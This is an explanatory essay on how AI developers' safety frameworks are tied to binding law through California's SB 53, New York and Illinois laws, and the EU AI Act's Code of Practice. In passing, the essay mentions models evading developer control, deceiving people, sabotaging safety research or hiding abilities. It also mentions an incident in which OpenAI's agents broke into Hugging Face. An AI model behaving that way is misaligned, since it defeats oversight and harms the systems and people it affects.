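# Connecting AI Companies' Safety Frameworks to Binding Law

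## Company safety frameworks, binding law and the gap between them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, what level of capability prompts it to act, and what safeguards it then applies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and about a dozen companies now have something similar. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but lawmakers have since started to build on them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union's AI Act leads developers to produce much the same document through a code of practice.

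Companies have the technical knowledge and, as long as a framework is voluntary, full control over what they promise. Public authorities can compel and punish companies, but often do not know enough to specify what a developer should do.

### What a safety framework contains

The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four capability thresholds. One concerns existing types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

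For models past that point, Anthropic promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users type and what Claude writes back. Under plans Anthropic published in October 2024, the classifier would update its score as Claude writes its answer. A slower second layer would look for threats afterwards, with a lightweight model scanning the traffic and passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers. Anthropic also hires people to attack the safeguards, pays bounties to outsiders who find a way through, and maintains security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

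Under the framework's standard for these safeguards, a developer should be able to argue strongly that its products or stolen weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. Its firm promise therefore covers the safeguards but not the result. That difference matters once a law refers to the document, because an inspector can check whether a classifier is running much more easily than whether an argument is strong.

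Other companies' frameworks share the same basic design but measure risk differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve frameworks and finds nine recurring elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to testing that draws out a model's full abilities. Even for biological weapons, the thresholds measure different things. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks for additional expected harm "at severe scale" over a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft rates the help a model gives on a scale from low to critical. Cohere's framework deals mainly with other risks,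 such as malware and discriminatory outputs. A statute that tells every developer to follow its own framework therefore holds each one to different requirements.

### From one company to a dozen

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic's RSP was the first example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks, adopt the necessary safeguards, and publish protocols for doing both. Only three of the sixteen already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024). Four more companies signed later.

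Most of the growth in frameworks came after the Seoul summit. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. The twelve that METR lists are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, six had published no framework, according to METR's undated index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. The Seoul commitments contain no penalty, so a signatory that publishes nothing risks only its reputation.

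Binding law may already have influenced companies' safety frameworks somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing is suggestive but does not prove that the deadlines were the cause. The Institute also judged that the new versions had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

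### What a voluntary framework lacks

Suppose Anthropic's engineers wanted to loosen the weapons classifiers because they were blocking too many harmless chemistry questions. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to keep its measures "equally or more robust" over time. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, interprets the policy and so would decide whether the looser classifiers met that standard. That officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the RSP did not allow the change, the same two people could propose an amendment. The board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, and the public might see the new text only on the day it took effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the first of them a complete rewrite. It still listed version 3.4 as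 current on 2 December.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board hears about those reports every quarter. About once a year an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. An outside review of that report is compulsory if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automating research and the published report omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

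In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found several places where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. To its credit, Anthropic published these findings without being required to. But the company itself had found the breaches, judged the risk minimal and then relaxed the rule, lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and no outsider had the power to object.

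This weakness is widespread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. These scores deserve some caution because they rate documents rather than conduct, involve judgement, and hold a young industry to the standards of industries with decades of practice. The findings on wording are harder to dismiss. Most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider cannot tell whether they have kept these promises. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside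 evaluators report their findings without interference.

A voluntary framework also binds only the companies that volunteer. In its RSP, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that a careful developer that paused by itself might let a less careful one take the lead. It thinks the recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

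### What legislators lack

Governments could in principle write the thresholds and safeguards into statute themselves, but the first obstacle is a lack of knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting leaves society exposed. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, so a legislature that wanted to specify a weapons classifier, for example, would have to ask the people who build them.

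Staff are also scarce. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović and Soder, 2025) examines the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models and where Prović works. The Office can demand information, gain access to models for testing and ask for safeguards, but these powers are of little use without staff who can scrutinise the systems of very well-resourced companies. Prović and Soder recommend following Britain, whose government AI institute hired experts directly from technology firms and leading research institutions. They also cite surveys in which 82% of American voters said technology executives cannot regulate themselves and 63% of respondents thought government regulators do not understand new technologies well enough.

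Company frameworks can also change much faster than law. By early December 2026, the United States Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them, but named time as its biggest problem because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Anthropic's RSP went through five versions in less than five months, so a statute that copied its text in January 2026 would have been out of date by March. Quick amendment lets a company replace an outdated test, but it also makes it easier to drop a burdensome commitment.

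### The AI Act's broad duties

The EU dealt with these shortages by legislating in general terms. The AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the authorities; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Developers that breach these duties can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and in extreme cases the Commission can have a model taken off the market.

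These duties do not specify how robust a weapons classifier must be. Prović and Soder explain that the drafters deliberately chose broad terms such as "state-of-the-art" so that the law would not go out of date. The meaning of "state-of-the-art" changes as the field advances, without another vote in parliament. However, a company cannot tell from the Act what would satisfy it. In Europe, private standards bodies normally supply that detail, but they can take years, and the duties were due to apply long before they could finish. Another document had to provide the detail, and the companies' own frameworks were the obvious model for it.

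### Which developers the laws cover

Lawmakers also needed a way to pick out the most capable models without having to test every model first. They settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. A common estimate for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in four more when the training procedure corrects it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes out at about 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would need about a month for that.

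The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also have large revenues. Compute is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training begins, but it is a crude measure of danger. The EU code's safety chapter was written for an expected 5 to 15 companies at a time, whereas Prović and Soder put the number of models above the EU threshold at about 33 in mid-2025. One company may have several of those models, but Prović and Soder still see a notable mismatch. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models cross it, and as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute and stay below it. The Commission can adjust the European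 threshold without a new act of parliament.

### Connectors

A connector is a rule or institution that gives a private safety framework legal effect, or that carries what the developer knows to a public authority. Four questions bring out how much any given connector achieves:

- Who writes the rule?
- Who checks whether the company follows it?
- Who may change it?
- What follows a breach?

For a purely voluntary framework, the answer to the first three questions is the company, and the answer to the fourth is embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some staff or customers. A connector replaces at least one of these answers. Replacing only one may achieve little, because the answers depend on each other. A large fine for breaking its own framework will not stop a company from switching off its weapons classifiers if it is allowed to delete them from the framework the day before. An independent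 auditor cannot do much with a promise to act "as appropriate". A detailed rule that only a legislature can change may protect the public well for a year and then require tests that no longer measure anything useful.

The most direct connector is an own-framework duty, a legal duty to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as in SB 53. The EU relies on its Code of Practice, which developers may sign and use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It may later rely on harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A regulator can accept a company's own risk assessment and check how the company reached it, or the law can assign that check to outside auditors and evaluators. An industry body can make and enforce rules for its members under a public regulator's supervision. Some connectors give the government information through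 incident reports, access to models for its testers, and legal protection for employees who speak to the authorities. Where no special statute applies, general law still does, and a court may treat a published safety promise as a statement that customers or investors were entitled to rely on.

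## Laws that bind a developer to its own published framework

With SB 53, California became the first American state to make a developer's own safety framework legally binding. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53 puts their recommendations into law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. It took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws closely modelled on it.

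### Who needs a framework and what it must describe

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the statute in the online archive AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting its training into stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. A start-up with a huge model and little revenue must still publish some basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027,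 and advise the legislature on changes.

The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
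- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack in which a human hacker closely directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

Within those limits, a large frontier developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics:

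- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying mitigations in response to the results
- reviewing the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
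- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that staff actually carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

Most of this resembles what the leading companies were already publishing. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that frameworks are an established industry practice, but said that not every developer follows the practice consistently enough to protect the public.

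The statute requires Anthropic to explain how it "approaches" mitigations for models that could help someone build a biological weapon. It does not require a classifier, or set a share of dangerous requests that a classifier must catch. A competitor could set its threshold much higher, promise a much weaker filter, and still cover the topic. An earlier draft of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required each developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", but the legislature dropped that phrase before passing the bill.

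### How the promise becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, every large frontier developer has to write a framework, publish it prominently, put it into practice and keep to it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run weapons classifiers on all public traffic, and its engineers switch them off for a week because they slow the product down. Before 2026 the company would have risked bad publicity, but now it has broken the law, even if nobody misused the model that week.

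Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists several separate grounds for a fine, one of which is that a large frontier developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The state does not also have to prove that the company lied or that the breach hurt anyone. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding and notes that they include whatever security practices the developer has announced.

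A million-dollar penalty is small for these companies. It is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, whereas the AI Act's maximum of 3% would be $15 million for a company at that threshold. A developer's total exposure depends on how a court would count violations, and the penalty section has no rule for this. A week without classifiers might count as one violation, seven, or one for each conversation the classifiers should have screened.

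SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. There is an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It doesn't cover breaches of the framework, so a company that breaks its own framework because it honestly misread it may escape liability for saying that it complied but still be liable for the breach. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that lies about its safeguards breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

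To enforce these requirements, the Attorney General has to find out what the company did. Some of the evidence comes from the transparency report that a large frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the risk assessments that the framework called for, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took to follow the framework. Companies can include this information in the system card, the long technical document that usually accompanies a new model. Readers can compare what the company promised with what it reports doing. The company can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and protected disclosures by employees may provide some of the information that the report leaves out.

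The company can still change the commitments in its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendments also adopted California's revenue threshold.

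The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's framework duty word for word, including the ten topics. But it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. Kodama and Chen read this as requiring more detailed frameworks than California does. New York also assigns the law to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations to implement it and may require developers to submit their frameworks.

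Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, returns to California's softer wording about how a developer "approaches" each topic and adds a yearly outside audit of compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

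| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the developer describes | How it "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Is breaking one's own framework punishable in itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
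| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Can an official approve or reject a framework? | No express power | No express power | No express power |

The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as a de facto national standard. A developer that operates nationwide will probably write one framework for all three states, in which case Californians would also read the detail that New York requires. The industry has not resisted much lately. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the state's House unanimously.

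### Enforced self-regulation and the missing approval

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed punishing companies for breaking rules they had written themselves. He developed the idea with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite thought that government rulebooks were too general, too slow to change and too easy for companies to satisfy on paper. He thought self-regulation was no better, because companies could ignore their own rules whenever following them became expensive.

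Under Braithwaite's alternative, the state orders each company to write rules for its own circumstances. The company submits them to a regulatory agency, and outside groups can comment before the agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lenient. The company then runs its own inspection unit, which the agency audits. If managers overrule the inspectors, the head of the unit must report this to the agency. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

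American coal mining law binds mine operators to safety plans they write themselves. The operator of an underground mine draws up a plan for supporting the roof, suited to that mine's geology, and a federal district manager has to approve it. A manager who thinks the proposed roof bolts are too far apart can refuse approval before anyone goes underground. Once the plan is approved, the operator must follow it, and inspectors can cite the operator for departing from it.

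Under SB 53 and its two successors, as in Braithwaite's scheme, companies write the rules and the state can punish breaches. But the three texts omit the scheme's middle step, because none expressly empowers an official to approve a framework or send it back. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and the Department of Technology advises on definitions, but a framework can take effect without either agency's approval.

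New York and Illinois come slightly closer to requiring a licence, because a large frontier developer may not operate there without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and its contact people. The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one. Nothing in either law allows an official to refuse the filing because the company's weapons safeguards are poor.

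Officials do have one indirect way to challenge a framework. All three laws punish a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, so an Attorney General could sue over a framework that omits one of the ten topics. In New York, the state could also argue that a vague paragraph is not "in detail". Either suit would come after publication and would concern whether the document covers what it should, so a framework that clearly and completely describes an inadequate safeguard would probably survive. New York's office might write regulations defining what counts as detail, but it is much less certain that its power to do so extends to judging whether a safeguard is good enough.

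Adding an approval step would have drawbacks. Braithwaite acknowledged that agencies would have to read and approve a great many company rulebooks, and that companies would try to write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law. The number of rulebooks is a smaller problem for frontier AI, where only about a dozen companies have frameworks. Frequent revisions are a bigger problem. For a framework that changes as often as Anthropic's, an agency would need staff who can judge each material change without delaying urgent fixes. Approval can also protect the company if an approved safeguard fails, because the company will cite the agency's approval in its defense.

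### What planning laws achieved elsewhere

Without the approval step, the three state laws look more like what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) classifies rules by the stage at which the government intervenes in a company's work. The government can require a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney. It can limit the result, such as the pollution leaving the chimney, and let the company decide how to meet the limit. Under management-based regulation, it intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, by requiring the company to study its own risks and work out how to reduce them.

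Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulating the planning makes most sense when the other two methods are difficult. No single technology will suit companies that differ a lot, and the government cannot enforce a limit on a result it cannot readily measure. In food safety, one of their examples, processing plants vary widely and testing every item for bacteria is impractical, so regulators have each plant identify where contamination could occur and set controls there. Frontier AI fits both conditions rather well, because safeguards differ between models and products and nobody can measure a small change in the probability of a catastrophe.

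However, a company's plan will protect the public only as far as the company has its own reasons to do so. A food processor has such a reason because it loses customers if its food makes them sick. But when a precaution costs a company more than it gains, the company may produce a plan that looks thorough and changes little. Coglianese and Lazer therefore expect that the state will have to specify and inspect more where private and public interests diverge. An AI developer has its own reasons to prevent a disaster, but it would bear only part of the damage, and strong safeguards can annoy customers and delay a release.

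The best-known test of whether such laws work comes from toxic chemicals. During the 1980s and 1990s, fourteen American states passed pollution-prevention planning laws, which required manufacturing plants to trace how they used and released toxic substances, look for ways to reduce them, and set goals. Most of the laws did not require a plant to carry out its plan. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) followed just over 31,000 plants over time and compared the changes at plants in states with planning laws to the changes at plants elsewhere. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants across the country report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release.

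Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30% more than other plants, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. But the difference lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. Bennear's results fit two plausible explanations. Plants may have come to treat planning as paperwork. Or they may have found the cheap savings when they wrote their first plans, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping a solvent they did not need, and had fewer left to find later.

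Her comparison over time removes fixed differences between plants, such as one being dirtier than another. It cannot entirely rule out that states with planning laws also took other steps to reduce pollution in the same years. The plants reported their own releases, and a pound of a mild chemical counts the same as a pound of a dangerous one. Still, a 30% difference is large for laws that mostly just required companies to make written plans.

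This is moderately encouraging for SB 53, which goes further by requiring companies to follow their plans. But the chemical plants had a financial incentive that AI developers lack, because a plant that released less solvent often bought less solvent too. They also had a number to reduce, which the public could look up every year. A developer that improves its weapons classifier has no comparable figure for catastrophes avoided, so neither the company nor the state would easily notice if its planning stopped working after six years.

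### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came about a month after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI considered it capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its own framework required.

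These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk, and found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". In its view, the safeguards are necessary only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it said the model had not shown that ability, citing substitute tests and the judgement of internal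 experts.

Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The group added that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 sets such a low standard.

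The allegation is unproven, and the outcome would depend largely on how a court read one passage of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI explained the passage in a document it published with the model, but SB 53 has no rule for resolving ambiguity in a framework, so it is unclear how much weight a judge should give that explanation. If the judge adopted the Midas Project's reading, the good-faith exception might excuse OpenAI's statements about compliance. It would not cover the missing safeguards themselves, where good faith could at most make the violation less severe. If the judge adopted OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI itself has no reliable test.

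Under Braithwaite's scheme, an agency would have reviewed the passage before OpenAI could rely on it. Any competent reviewer would have asked whether the safeguards applied to high cyber risk alone or only in combination with autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to choose one reading when no product launch depended on the answer. The complaint supports adding an approval step more strongly than it supports a charge of bad faith against OpenAI.

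The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It later announced an investigation of OpenAI over a different event, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announces that the office has served a subpoena on the company and is continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law. The state sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, but its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not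 SB 53.

### Flexibility and the weak promise

The case for letting companies write the rules rests mainly on their expertise and on what legislators can learn from them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. The law lets developers design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can check their claims. On this view, the law mainly produces information, since legislators can watch a dozen companies try different thresholds and safeguards and later require the ones that work.

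These laws also have a benefit that does not depend on later legislation. When a framework was voluntary, a company under pressure from a competitor could quietly skip an expensive step. Now the compliance team can tell the product team that skipping it is illegal. Even a small fine may give more influence to employees who already wanted the company to keep its promise.

The objection is that the law punishes broken promises rather than low standards. If two developers both switch off their weapons classifiers for a week, one that had promised to run them on all traffic at all times could be fined, while one that had promised only "safeguards as appropriate" could argue that it judged the classifiers inappropriate that week. Because the more specific promise carries more legal risk, lawyers who review a framework before publication will suggest vaguer wording. Stelling and colleagues found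 that such phrases were already common when frameworks were voluntary, and SB 53 gives companies a new reason to keep them.

How serious this is depends on whether anything counteracts it. Publication helps a little, since journalists, customers and rival companies can compare frameworks and embarrass the companies with the weakest ones. It probably works best against obvious omissions, such as a framework with no thresholds, and worst against weak technical safeguards that few outsiders can evaluate. New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" should help more, because it is harder to write a detailed description without committing to something an investigator can check. But a company can also describe a weak safeguard in detail, and the public would then be poorly protected even if the Attorney General enforced the promise perfectly.

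Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks still has some use, because the leading companies have made some specific promises and it is better that they can be fined for breaking them. But the objection does show that this duty cannot set a minimum standard on its own, and a larger fine would not change that. Raising California's maximum from $1 million to $30 million would put more pressure on a developer that made a precise promise but have almost no effect on one that wrote "as appropriate". A minimum has to come from outside the company, such as from the statute itself, an agency that can reject a framework, or a more detailed document that the law refers to.

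Companies may accept such a minimum more readily than they once did. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reported in August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, that the company now wanted the law to go further. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That possibility is a reason to be careful about who drafts the minimum. Requiring a particular test that only the largest laboratories can afford would burden their rivals, but requiring companies to state exactly when a safeguard applies would cost very little and would have settled most of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

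## The EU Code of Practice as a route to compliance with the AI Act

In the European Union, officials can measure a developer's framework against the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a detailed document that the developer did not write. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are compulsory, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

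### From Article 55 to a company's framework

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that cover at least these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the current wording of both articles. The Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties and publishes its conclusion. Its assessment takes account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Both bodies have confirmed that this Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer may therefore "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55.

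If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, Article 55 requires the developer to "assess and mitigate" that risk but gives little further detail. Under the Code, the developer has to define measurable levels of risk in advance and decide what safeguards each level calls for. The developer's own framework contains the specifics, such as a score on a particular test and a classifier that must run once a model exceeds that score. The developer writes these commitments, but outsiders have decided what they must cover and how the developer must justify them.

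Relying on a code gives a company less protection than complying with a harmonised standard. A developer that meets such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must initially assume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Signatories of the Code get no such presumption. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an essay by Henry Papadatos, who had commented on the drafts, incorrectly says that the Code grants one.

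| Route | What the developer shows | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | Presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers |
| Code of Practice | That it follows the Code | Evidence of compliance, which the Commission may still find insufficient |
| Neither | That its own measures are adequate | No presumption; the Commission assesses the measures individually |

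Article 55 also treats the Code as a stopgap, because developers may rely on it only "until a harmonised standard is published".

The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision adopted under the scrutiny of the member states, and give the code "general validity within the Union". The Act did not define what this would mean for a company that had not signed, but one possible reading was that the Commission could extend a code beyond its signatories. The Digital Omnibus deleted the approval power. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect, six days before enforcement began. The Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. The Commission can still write binding common rules itself if the AI Office finds a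 code inadequate.

The deletion left some untidy wording. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, though the approval procedure is gone. The amending regulation's preamble explains that an adequate assessment is enough, but it cites Article 54(2), which concerns companies' representatives in the EU, presumably by mistake for Article 55(2). This wording is unlikely to make any difference in practice.

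### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code over eleven months. More than 1,000 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented on it, as Prović and Soder describe. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by about ten weeks, so companies had 23 days between the Code's publication and the start of their duties.

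Companies and the American government were pressing the Commission to ease the rules during this time. Papadatos mentions a letter in which 46 chief executives unsuccessfully asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in certain regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the starting date of Article 55.

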